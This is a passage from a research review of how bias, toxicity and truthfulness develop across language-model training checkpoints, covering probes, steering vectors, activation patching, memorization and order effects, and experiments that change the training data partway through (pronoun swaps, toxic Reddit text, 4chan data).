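The probe's average accuracy on the loaded-word pairs reached 94% by step 4,000 and was only 95% at step 36,000. The fragility paper argues that accuracy levels off too early to show how the representation changes afterwards. It instead measures the distinction's robustness as the smallest amount of random noise that, when added to the activations, pushes the probe's accuracy below 60%.

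Critical noise depends on the size of the activations as well as on how well they separate moral from neutral sentences. In the first results, its average fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but this large late drop may not mean that the distinction became more fragile. If the average activations for moral and neutral sentences are two units apart and every activation shrinks by half, the averages will be one unit apart. The same noise will then obscure the distinction more, even though the relative separation hasn't changed.

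When the paper rescaled the activations to a common size, critical noise rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. So the warning about accuracy is sound, but the corrected measure provides little evidence of later change in this model. The gender unit is a clearer example, because gender became much more concentrated in the Wikipedia model while the full probe's accuracy rose only modestly.

Fragility did differ in a fine-tuning experiment. Three copies of the step 1,000 checkpoint were fine-tuned, one on traditional stories with morals, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on unrelated prose. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. After correction for scale, the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise (1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two). The evidence is borderline, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the repeated-statement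 and story copies runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

### Steering a finished model with an older direction

To test whether these directions affect the output, Qian and colleagues used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions to make a steering vector from checkpoint 179, halfway through Amber's pretraining. They added it to AmberChat, an assistant built from the finished model, and compared its effect with that of a vector from AmberChat itself.

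| Measure | No steering | Halfway vector | AmberChat's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| Toxic texts (ToxiGen) | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 60.1% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 36.6% | 33.6% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | 25.9% | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| Reading (RACE) | 39.0% | 38.8% | 39.4% |
| Stereotype questions (StereoSet) | 53.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

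The share of informative answers fell only from 94.8% to 93.4%, so empty answers do not explain the gain in truthfulness. On MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, AmberChat began less than 12 points above chance and lost about a quarter of that margin. Qian and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as slight. AmberChat's accuracy on the stereotype questions fell to 50%, which is chance on a two-way choice.

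Steering with a vector made from toxic and harmless statements, at a strength of 0.5, roughly halved the share of toxic outputs and barely increased prediction error. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but led to repetition and gibberish. Steering towards one desirable property can also make another worse. A vector made from StereoSet raised accuracy on the stereotype questions to 58.0% but reduced the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 37% to 29%.

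The halfway vector worked about as well as AmberChat's own, so the direction was still useful after another half of pretraining and the fine-tuning that followed. But the experiment does not show that the halfway checkpoint itself used this direction. Qian and colleagues also found that checkpoints with higher probe accuracy tended to supply better steering vectors. This suggests that directions become easier to probe and more useful for steering at the same time, although both could improve simply because the model is learning language.

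Maruyama and Pace got weaker results in OLMo 3. They added harmfulness directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant and measured how often it refused a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, it refused about 31% of them. The earliest directions often made the output incoherent and didn't reliably control refusals even when scaled down. Directions from about step 100,000 (some 420 billion tokens) onwards had modest and predictable effects, and those from post-training had much stronger effects.

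Harmful prompts were separable in the activations long before the directions could steer the assistant. But the early directions may have failed because later training changed how the model's activations were organised. The directions became less similar as the checkpoints grew further apart, and they shifted most between the base model and the first stage of post-training. An early direction may therefore have influenced the early model's behaviour even if it had little effect on the finished model.

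The choice of behaviour may also explain why the OLMo 3 directions worked less well than Amber's. A base model has had little training in refusing requests, so a direction from pretraining may not engage the parts of the assistant that produce refusals. Maruyama and Pace note that refusal and harmfulness are separate. Pushing the activations towards harmfulness sometimes made the assistant refuse almost everything, but pushing them the other way reduced refusals only modestly.

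### Toxicity in the activations and in the output

Waldis and colleagues measured both the activations and the generated text of the same OLMo 7B checkpoints. They trained probes to predict a toxicity score instead of a yes-or-no label, and evaluated them by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. Both this correlation and the toxicity of the generated text were close to their final values by step 100,000. After that, the probe results mainly became more consistent between repeated fits. The first two checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the internal or the outward change came first.

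Across six finished base models, activations on a prompt predicted the prompt's toxicity with a correlation of up to 0.83, and the toxicity of its worst continuation with a correlation of up to 0.67. The signal was strongest in the first third of the layers.

The models wrote more of the kinds of toxicity that their activations represented more strongly. But when models were compared with each other, those that carried more information about a toxic prompt into their own text wrote less toxic continuations, with a correlation of −0.89. This comparison mixes base models with assistants, so much of the correlation may reflect post-training.

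Waldis and colleagues tested for a causal effect by skipping one layer at a time in OLMo 7B, from layer 2 to layer 10. Worst-case toxicity rose by about 2 points out of 100 on average and by about 6 when they skipped layer 7. They conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity helps the model write less toxic text. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so the test does not isolate this information.

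### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues used a more targeted method, activation patching, to find where stereotype preferences arise. Take the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and its counterpart with "diligent". The method has three steps:

1. Run both sentences normally and record the activations and the log-probability difference (LPD) between them.
2. Run them again with random noise added to the embedding of "Italy", which weakens the cue for the stereotype.
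3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activation at one token and one layer.

The share of the lost preference that returns is

(restored LPD − noisy LPD) ÷ (normal LPD − noisy LPD)

For gender in the 1B OLMo 2, noise reduced the LPD from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the first layer's activation at the noisy word raised it to about 0.21, recovering 70% of the drop. Some of this recovery is expected because this activation is very close to where the noise entered. The noise removed only 40% of the original preference, so the rest must come from something else which patching does not locate, perhaps from one ending being more common in general.

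Yahia and colleagues compared base models and assistants from three families, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Across gender, race and profession, the share recovered at any layer differed by at most 0.17 between a base model and its assistant. They also moved activations in both directions between each base model and its assistant. At the first layer, the results were within 0.024 of those from using the model's own activations, even for the preferences that became stronger after post-training.

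This stability is unsurprising because post-training barely changed the weights. The typical similarity between base model and assistant weights was 0.995 for OLMo 2 and at least 0.987 for the other two families, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in the same direction. The families differed from one another much more than base models differed from their assistants. Restoring the attention outputs near the first layer recovered 78% of the lost gender preference in Qwen2.5 but only 1% in Llama 3.2, so the models do not all share a single "bias layer".

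The harmfulness directions in OLMo 3, by contrast, shifted sharply at the start of post-training. Differences in models and methods may explain the contrast, but the training goal may also contribute. Post-training teaches an assistant how to respond to harmful requests, but may include little about the stereotypes in StereoSet.

### Where the measures part ways

Internal and outward measures disagree in at least six cases:

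| Case | Internal measure | Outward measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia LSTM after the first pass | Bias in the embeddings keeps growing | Bias in sentence similarity stays level |
| OLMo 3 near the start of training | Harmful and harmless prompts are easy to separate | The directions do not reliably steer the assistant |
| Base models and their assistants | Assistants hold more information about the prompt's toxicity | Assistants write less toxic text |
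| Models trained specifically to avoid toxicity | They hold less information, even about the prompt's length | They write less toxic text |
| Assistants given the same text with different instructions | Information about its toxicity hardly changes | Toxicity varies by up to 0.09 |
| OLMo 2 1B before and after post-training | The same layers matter | Preferences about gender and profession become somewhat stronger |

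Surface cues are the best explanation for the OLMo 3 case, because the separation existed before the model had learned anything. A common check on probes would not have detected this. Waldis and colleagues reassigned the toxicity scores at random and confirmed that their probes could not predict the shuffled scores, which shows that the probes are too simple to fit arbitrary labels. But swearwords correlate with the true labels, so a probe that detects only swearwords would also pass this check.

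The Amber curves lack a baseline from the same probe on untrained weights. If the probe scored 90% at step 0 and 95% at the end, pretraining would have added five points, not the 45 suggested by comparison with chance (50%). The baseline could make the early rise in the curves look much smaller, or confirm that most of it came from training.

Neither explanation fits the comparison of base models with their assistants, because both kinds of model had been pretrained and received the same prompts, with the same word cues. It is more likely that post-training changed how the later layers use the information. The two ways of reducing toxicity in the table also had opposite effects on the activations, so a probe result alone cannot show whether a model will write toxic text.

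During pretraining, models may plausibly hold information they do not yet use, but this is largely untested. The steering experiments applied old vectors to finished assistants. Researchers could instead steer each checkpoint with its own direction and compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. If a checkpoint has high probe accuracy on well-matched prompts but its own direction has no more effect than the random vector, the model probably isn't using the distinction yet.

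## Can a change in behaviour be traced to the data seen at that point?

Researchers can rarely trace a change in a model's behaviour to the text it had just been trained on. Developers shuffle the corpus before pretraining, so long stretches of it are much alike, and the timing of a change depends mostly on what the model can learn at that stage. The evidence that the corpus as a whole shapes a model's stereotypes is stronger, though mostly correlational.

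### Why one stretch of text looks like another

For most of training, a Pythia model trains on 1,024,000 sequences between consecutive checkpoints. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 links nurses with women. In a shuffled corpus, the stretches between checkpoints will contain 1,024 such sequences on average, and 95% of them will contain between 961 and 1,087. If the model's preference for "she" in sentences about nurses jumped during one stretch, the text from that stretch would be a poor explanation, because the model had trained on nearly the same number of examples in every earlier stretch.

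Training runs with different data orders support this reasoning. Stereotype scores rose early in all ten 410M Pythia runs, and Chang and colleagues found that token learning curves also had similar timing across runs.

The argument is weaker for rare associations. If a link between two words occurs in one sequence in a million, more than a third of the stretches of training data will not contain it, so the model's first exposure could come early or late by chance.

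Mid-training is the main exception, because developers change the mix of text. Sycophancy jumped in the 7B OLMo 3 soon after such a change, so the new text is an obvious possible cause, though not the only one. But a new mix doesn't always change behaviour. The 1B OLMo 2's overall stereotype score hardly changed during mid-training.

### Recovering the text between two checkpoints

Pythia is the easiest suite for this kind of search. Take the gap between "male" and "female" answers that opened in the 6.9B model after about step 80,000. To see what the model read over the next 1,000 steps, a researcher would:

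1. Download the tokenized files for the version of the Pile that the model used.
2. Run EleutherAI's script to rebuild the data loader, and save the 1,000 batches that follow step 80,000.
3. Convert the tokens back into text with Pythia's tokenizer.

This produces about 2.1 billion tokens, far too many to read, so the researcher has to count words or run a classifier.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents strong evidence that the 2.8B model labelled "deduped" was trained on the original Pile. Anyone who relies on the label to recover the training batches will probably get the wrong ones.

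Finding something unusual in the batches a model saw when its behaviour changed is weak evidence that it caused the change. If a researcher checks 1,000 word pairs and flags any whose count is unusual at the 5% level, about 50 will qualify by chance. The researcher should choose the suspect feature in advance and compare how often it appears in those batches with how often it appears in many other stretches of the training data.

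The decisive test is counterfactual retraining, which restarts training from a checkpoint before the change and replaces the suspect passages with similar ones. A second run should instead replace the same number of randomly chosen passages, to show how much the result varies regardless of which passages are replaced. Moving the suspect passages to a later point in training would also help. If the change in behaviour moves with them, they are the likely cause.

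Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to calculate the effect of individual training examples, which is known as data attribution. Biderman and colleagues warn in their 2026 position paper that this work often confuses two questions. The first is how much an example would matter on average if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again. The second is how much the example affected a specific model, given the order of its training data. Only an answer to the second question can explain a change at a particular step of a particular run.

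Influence functions are a well-known method of this kind. They estimate the weights that a model would have had without a training example x:

weights without x ≈ actual weights + (1/N) × H⁻¹ × g

Here N is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the loss on x, and H describes how the loss curves around the current weights. In the 2023 Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues suggested that the suite's detailed data records could help researchers use influence functions to study bias.

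However, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that the formula relies on assumptions that language models usually violate. One is that training has converged, so that the gradient of the total loss is zero. This is false for a checkpoint in the middle of a run, where the method would have to work to explain a change in behaviour.

### Do models learn the associations that are common in their text?

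Yahia and colleagues asked a more tractable question, which is whether the word associations in a corpus predict the stereotypes that a model favours. They measured association by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how common each word is:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [(c₄₀(u, v) + 1) × M ÷ ((c(u) + 1) × (c(v) + 1))]

M is the number of words in the sample, and c(u) and c(v) are the number of times u and v occur in it. The count c₄₀(u, v) is the number of occurrences of u with v within 40 words on either side. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

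Consider an invented pair, "The librarian was quiet" and "The librarian was loud". Suppose that "librarian" occurs 10,000 times in a sample of one billion words:

| | "quiet" | "loud" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the sample | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Occurrences of "librarian" with the word nearby | 160 | 40 |
| PMI with "librarian" | 7.3 | 6.4 |

"Quiet" occurs near "librarian" four times as often as "loud" does, but it is also twice as common overall. The difference in PMI is about 1, so the association is about twice as strong after adjusting for word frequency. Under this formula, unrelated words have a PMI of about log₂ 80, or 6.3, rather than zero, because a window of 80 words gives the second word 80 chances to appear. This offset cancels when one PMI is subtracted from the other.

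Yahia and colleagues calculated this difference for the pairs in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. At each checkpoint, they correlated its rank with the rank of the model's bias on the same pair, after removing whatever part of each ranking they could predict from word frequencies and sentence length. This precaution is useful because early scores depend heavily on both.

The untrained models showed no correlation. From step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2 it rose sharply early in pretraining, then stayed fairly stable. When the team split the pairs by type of bias, most types in both finished base models had a positive correlation whose confidence interval excluded zero, so the overall result does not come from one kind of stereotype.

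This supports the idea that models learn stereotypes as ordinary word associations, but it does not link a change in behaviour to the text the model was trained on at that time. Yahia and colleagues compared every checkpoint with the same fixed word counts. For Pythia, the counts came from the first 10,000 training steps, so at step 2,000 the model had not yet trained on four-fifths of the counted text. The method works because the text is shuffled, so counts from one stretch can represent the rest. For the same reason, it cannot show that one stretch mattered more than another.

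The correlation could also arise because the people who wrote the benchmarks and the people who wrote the web pages both drew on stereotypes that are common in English. Word counts from a corpus that Pythia was not trained on might then predict its preferences almost as well. Researchers could check this by correlating Pythia's scores with the OLMo counts, and OLMo's scores with the Pythia counts. The most informative pairs would be those for which the two corpora differ.

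PMI also does not reflect what a sentence means. "The librarian was anything but quiet" counts towards the association between "librarian" and "quiet", and so does a paragraph that contains both words but doesn't connect them.

### Comparing 25 corpora

Training otherwise identical models on different text comes closer to testing whether the data causes a change in behaviour. Yahia and colleagues scored 25 models from the DataDecide suite, which have different data recipes but the same architecture, training settings and number of training tokens (100 billion).

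Some of the recipes leave out part of Dolma 1.7, whose sources include web pages, Reddit posts, code and Flan, a collection of instruction-style tasks:

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| All of Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Without Flan | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Without code and mathematics | 56.5% | 61.6% |

Removing Reddit, a plausible source of social bias, hardly changed either total. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, while race scores moved in opposite directions on the two. No difference in this table is large enough to rule out random variation between seeds, so the comparison can't exclude a small effect of Reddit, but it gives no evidence of a large one. All models were trained on the same number of tokens, so removing Reddit meant training on more text from every other source,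 and the result depends partly on that replacement text.

Stricter filtering gives a clearer pattern. CrowS-Pairs scores fell from 59.2% with all of DCLM-Baseline to 55.4% with only the 10% that a classifier rated most educational, and to 52.0% with the top 3%. StereoSet scores also fell, from 61.9% to 60.3% and then 60.0%. A consistent ordering across three runs is better evidence than a difference between two. But a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, another corpus selected for educational value, scored 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs, so educational text does not guarantee a low score.

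Scores differed much more between types of bias than between recipes. The disability score was at least 67.7% under every recipe, and the sexual orientation score never exceeded 49.5%. OLMo 2 and Pythia show the same contrast. Perhaps all large English corpora contain similar associations. The benchmark could also be responsible, since the sexual orientation score was already far below 50% in untrained models. A category's score is therefore weak evidence about what a particular corpus contains.

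### Occupations in Dolma and in OLMo's output

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) directly compared a corpus with a model's output. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents from Dolma and looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and gendered words such as "she" or "him". They left out text that mentioned both genders.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women were underrepresented in most occupations even compared with US employment statistics.

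Thaler and colleagues measured how stereotyped an occupation was by how far its gendered words were from an even split between male and female. An occupation with 87% male words and 13% female words would score 0.37, which was the average for construction and extraction. Healthcare support scored 0.01 and cleaning 0.02. Women hold most of the jobs in some of these low-scoring sectors, so an even split can be a sign that the corpus mentions women too rarely.

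Thaler and colleagues then had OLMo 7B continue sentences about each occupation, using 23 prompts and four sampling settings. The base model tended to write about women in the occupations that Dolma associated with women, a correlation they describe as strong. Changing the prompt or sampling settings made little difference. In the instruction-tuned versions, the correlation with Dolma was only moderate, and one version wrote about women more often than men in most occupations.

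The female share was slightly smaller in the base model's output than in Dolma, which Thaler and colleagues interpret as the model amplifying the bias. They subtract the female share in the corpus from the female share in the model's output and average the difference over all occupations. This measure tracks the overall representation of women and can miss a growing stereotype. If the female share for carpenters fell from 10% in the corpus to 5% in the output, and the share for secretaries rose from 80% to 85%, both jobs would become more stereotyped, but the average difference would be zero.

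Gender is also measured differently in the corpus and the output. "She called the plumber" counts as a female sentence about plumbers in Dolma, even though the plumber may be a man. In a prompt such as "On a typical day, the plumber", the plumber is the subject, so a pronoun that follows is more likely to refer to the plumber. This difference could explain some of the apparent amplification.

As with word associations, most occupations would probably rank in a similar order in another large English corpus. The study is good evidence that OLMo's output resembles its training text, but it cannot show when in training the resemblance appeared, because it compares a whole corpus with a finished model.

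### Does a model remember later passages better?

If the order of the training text matters, the effect should be easiest to find in memorization, where researchers know which passage to look for and when the model was trained on it. Their answer to whether order affects memorization has changed since 2023.

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues predicted that models would memorize passages seen later in training more, because there is less training afterwards to absorb them into a general representation. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then tested whether the number of memorized sequences per batch followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if memorized sequences occurred independently at a constant rate. With an average of two per batch, for example, 13.5% of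 batches would have none.

The Poisson distribution fitted the 12B model's results very well. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, so developers could not protect sensitive passages by moving them to the start or end of training.

A good fit of this kind does not rule out a gentle trend. If the average rate rose steadily from 1.9 memorized sequences per batch at the start of training to 2.1 at the end, the variance of the counts over all batches would be 2.003, compared with 2 for a constant rate, and the two distributions would look identical on a graph. The memorization test also counts only exact matches, so it misses any passage that became more probable without becoming the model's exact output.

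Lesci and colleagues used a continuous measure and a comparison group. They tracked the log-probability of about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out sequences across the Pythia checkpoints, during the first pass through the deduplicated Pile. They defined memorization as the effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict that passage, and estimated it with a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

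memorization = change for passages the model read − change for held-out passages

The second term removes the improvement that would have happened anyway as the model got better at English. Here is an invented example, in which the model reads the training passages between the first two checkpoints:

| Average log-probability | Before | Just after | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages | −5,000 | −4,950 | −4,890 |
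| Held-out passages | −5,010 | −4,990 | −4,905 |

Just after the model trains on one group of passages, its predictions have improved by 50 on that group and by 20 on the other, so memorization, the difference, is 30. By the last checkpoint the improvements are 110 and 105, so memorization has dropped to 5, even though the model predicts the training passages better than it did just after training on them. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had read neither.

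The immediate effect of training on a passage was larger early in training and followed the learning rate. Most of this effect then faded. Averaged over all passages, the decline levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model was trained on them, and the smallest model retained no detectable effect. At the end of the first pass through the data, the remaining effect was strongest for the most recent passages. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training store new text strongly but also overwrite what came before, while the smaller updates later on preserve more.

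Kuditipudi and colleagues confirmed the recency effect in Pythia and three generations of OLMo. They took up to a million 64-token passages per model and correlated the probability the model assigned to each passage with the passage's position in training. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so in one version of the test they subtracted the log-probability assigned by a reference model, ideally one trained on much the same text in a different order. This cut the number of passages they needed about tenfold.

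The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1, so position explains at most about 1% of the variation in rank. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero and can't be distinguished from chance, but with a million passages it is ten standard errors from zero. Contrary to the original Pythia result, training order therefore does have an effect, but a small one.

These small traces last a long time. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo 7B's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training. They also generated text from OLMo 2 models whose mid-training used the same 50 billion tokens in different orders, and a few hundred tokens of text were often enough to identify which model had produced it.

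In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues describe this sequence as a good example of scientific progress, because the researchers stated a prediction first and improved their methods in response to a negative result. They also describe research by Duan and colleagues, who found that models are most "absorbent" about 10–20% of the way through training, which in Pythia would be between about steps 14,000 and 29,000. Before then, a model has more unused capacity but may not yet have learned enough language to store a passage efficiently.

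A model can absorb new passages most readily early in training and still remember late passages best when training ends, because absorbing a passage is different from retaining it. The evidence on absorption is less settled, however. The same position paper cites results in which later checkpoints memorize new passages more readily, even passages unlike their training data. Predicting which passages a model will memorize also remains an open problem.

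### Memorizing a passage and absorbing an association

Bias scores depend mainly on general associations, which appear in many training passages. If one sequence in 10,000 links nurses with women, a Pythia model trains on about 100 such sequences every 1,000 steps and over 14,000 in the whole run. The model can learn this association even if it forgets the wording of every example.

A simple calculation shows how little a single stretch of training would matter. Suppose each example strengthens the association by the same amount, and this effect halves every 10,000 steps. After a long period of training on the same mix, the latest 1,000 steps would account for about 7% of the association's strength, and a stretch of the same length 50,000 steps earlier would account for about 0.2%. Because recent text would count for more, changing the mix could shift the association fairly quickly. If the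 mix stays the same, new examples offset the decay and the association's strength hardly changes.

The ten 410M Pythia runs ended with similar totals, which is consistent with this. The order of the text may matter more for single professions or small groups, which have few relevant passages in the corpus.

Memorization could also distort a bias score if a benchmark sentence appears word for word in the training text. The model might then favour the stereotyped version because it was trained on that sentence, regardless of what it has learned about the group. If the corpus is open, researchers can search it for the benchmark sentences and leave out any they find.

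Toxicity probably depends on general patterns too, because common insults and swearwords occur in many documents. But the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are the first halves of real web sentences. If a sentence was widely copied, a model may complete it from memory, and the toxicity score for that prompt would reflect one memorized text. Researchers could test for this by comparing each toxic continuation with the second half of the original sentence.

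Such cases are probably a minority. According to the position paper, a model must be trained on a passage repeatedly to memorize it word for word, and many apparent exceptions are templates or common phrases that a model can reconstruct. However, memorization is not sharply separate from ordinary language use. In experiments the paper describes, more than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorized tokens relied only on components that it also uses for ordinary language.

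## What happens when the training data are changed partway through?

Changing the training text can shift a model's measured gender bias even in the last 7% of pretraining, when the learning rate is close to its lowest. Biderman and colleagues showed this in Pythia by replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Other researchers have added toxic text, refusals of harmful requests or stories about well-behaved AI systems at chosen points in training. Late changes often worked in these experiments, at least when researchers tested the model immediately afterwards. It is unclear whether early changes work better, because none of the experiments on bias, toxicity or values compared the same amount of changed text early and late in pretraining.

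### Feminine pronouns at the end of Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues used counterfactual retraining on the Pythia models that had learned from the deduplicated Pile:

1. They took the checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens, or about 10,000 steps, before the end of training.
2. In the text that remained, they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so that "he" became "she".
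3. They resumed training on this text, in the original order, until the end of the run.
4. They scored the original and retrained models on WinoBias and on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs.

They did this for the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models. They also ran a longer version for the 1.4B model, starting 63 billion tokens (21% of training, or about 30,000 steps) before the end.

The WinoBias score fell in all five retrained models. In the 6.9B model it started above 0.5, which indicates a preference for stereotyped pronouns, and ended below 0.5. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell in all five, most clearly in the larger models, which started with higher scores. General language ability declined little, with only a marginal loss on LAMBADA.

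Each retraining was run only once, but the scores moved in a consistent direction. If the swap had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall on a given benchmark only about 3% of the time.

The low learning rate makes the result more striking. Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak, and it is down to about 11% when the last 7% of training begins. The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly indicates how far the weights can move. The last 10,000 steps contribute about 1.3% of that sum, and the last 30,000 about 5%. The models had also started their second pass through the data by then, so they had already been trained on the same passages with the original pronouns.

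### What the pronoun swap changed

The swap altered two things at once. It weakened the link between "he" and jobs such as mechanic, but it also made feminine pronouns far more common everywhere. A model that had simply become more likely to answer "her" to any question would get a lower WinoBias score too. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of questions about jobs that people associate with men and with women:

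| Model | "Him" for men's jobs | "Her" for women's jobs | WinoBias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 0.70 |
| More likely to answer "her" for every job | 30% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Always answers "her" | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Stereotypes reversed | 30% | 60% | 0.45 |

With balanced questions, a uniform shift towards "her" can lower the score to 0.5 but no further. To get below 0.5, a model has to choose "him" more often for women's jobs than for men's jobs. The reversal in the 6.9B model may therefore reflect more than pronoun frequency. Perhaps the swap most affected jobs that had usually appeared with "he", and the model overcorrected.

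However, the model may simply have favored "her" regardless of the job. If "him" were the stereotyped answer to 55% of the questions, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.45 without having reversed any stereotype. Separate scores for the two kinds of job would show whether this happened.

The CrowS-Pairs results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. More frequent feminine pronouns would raise the score on pairs whose stereotyped sentence contains "she" and lower it on pairs whose stereotyped sentence contains "he", so the total depends partly on the mix of pairs.

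A balanced change to the text would separate the two effects better. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continued BERT's pretraining on text balanced in this way. The study collected news sentences that contained one of 60 occupations and a gendered pronoun or name, kept each original, and added a copy with the gender reversed, so that each occupation appeared equally often with male and female words. If the same treatment lowered Pythia's scores, a general preference for "she" would be an unlikely cause.

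Researchers can also change fewer documents. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) picked test items on which a checkpoint showed gender bias, then searched the text the model had been trained on since the previous checkpoint for documents mentioning the same professions. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in only those documents, retrained from the earlier checkpoint and compared the result with the original. They conclude that existing methods of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases. This fits the idea that a model learns a stereotype from a large amount of text, much of it used in training long before the part the researchers changed.

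The Pythia experiment also had no early swap for comparison. The longer run on the 1.4B model started earlier, but it also lasted longer and had a higher average learning rate, so it can't isolate the effect of timing. Biderman and colleagues measured the models right after the last swapped batch, when the swapped text should have its strongest influence. Nobody knows how much of the change would have survived another 10,000 steps of ordinary text, or post-training.

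### Toxic text in the last thousand steps

A small amount of text can change a model's toxicity near the end of training. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) resumed OLMo 1B from its second-to-last numbered checkpoint, 737, and trained it for the remaining 1,020 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. If the checkpoints are numbered in thousands of steps, that is the last 0.14% of the run.

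They replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. Even these documents were mostly mild. Of the 212 million added tokens, 97 million were in sentences that a classifier labeled non-toxic, 81 million in possibly toxic sentences and 34 million in definitely toxic ones.

The aim was to teach the model to recognize toxic text without teaching it to write any. Ordinary training does both, because it rewards the model for predicting every token. Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss for toxic tokens:

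loss = − Σ (ordinary tokens) log p − Σ (toxic tokens) f

p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. In the masked version, f is zero, so training does not reward the model for predicting an insult. In the "unlikelihood" version, f is log(1 − p), which penalizes the model for giving the insult a high probability. Both versions keep the toxic tokens in the context. For example, in a sentence where a fan insults a referee "and the club banned him", the masked version does not train the model to produce the insult, but it does train it to predict what follows, and the insult helps with that prediction.

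Wang and colleagues compared these versions with the released OLMo 1B, a model trained normally on all the added text, and a model trained only on the non-toxic sentences in that text. They ran each new treatment three times, with different data orders and Reddit documents. To measure toxicity, they gave each model 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the most probable continuation with Perspective. To measure recognition, they trained probes on reader comments.

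| Training on the added text | Toxicity of output | Recognition of toxic comments | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | Lowest | Worst | 18.78 |
| Non-toxic sentences only | Below normal training | No improvement | 17.19 |
| Everything, trained normally | Highest | Better | 17.41 |
| Masked loss | Below normal training | Better still | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood loss | Below normal training | Better still | 17.91 |

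All the retrained models had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83 on Dolma, so the changes did not damage general language ability. The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the masked version, perhaps because its training discouraged anything that resembled Reddit. After a short round of instruction tuning, the models trained with the two altered losses still had the best combination of low toxicity and good recognition.

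These results show that toxic output can rise within about a thousand steps of a change in the training text. The outcome also depends on the loss function, since training on the same passages with a different loss can make the model less toxic. But the model had been trained on little toxic text beforehand, and the experiment did not test whether a model that already produced abusive text would stop.

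### 4chan text throughout pretraining

Filtering out toxic text from the start has a drawback that appears only when developers later try to correct the model. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, researchers trained models with the OLMo 1B design from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the mix, in steps of five percentage points. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so runs with more 4chan text were longer, up to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained two models with different seeds for each mix.

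Base models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, but they also became easier to detoxify. The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last figure in each cell is prediction error, which rises when a model loses general ability.

| Treatment | No 4chan: ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts / error | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts / error |
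|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
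| Preference training | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, preference training lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points in the clean model but by 33 points in the model trained on 4chan data. Training on example answers made much less difference.

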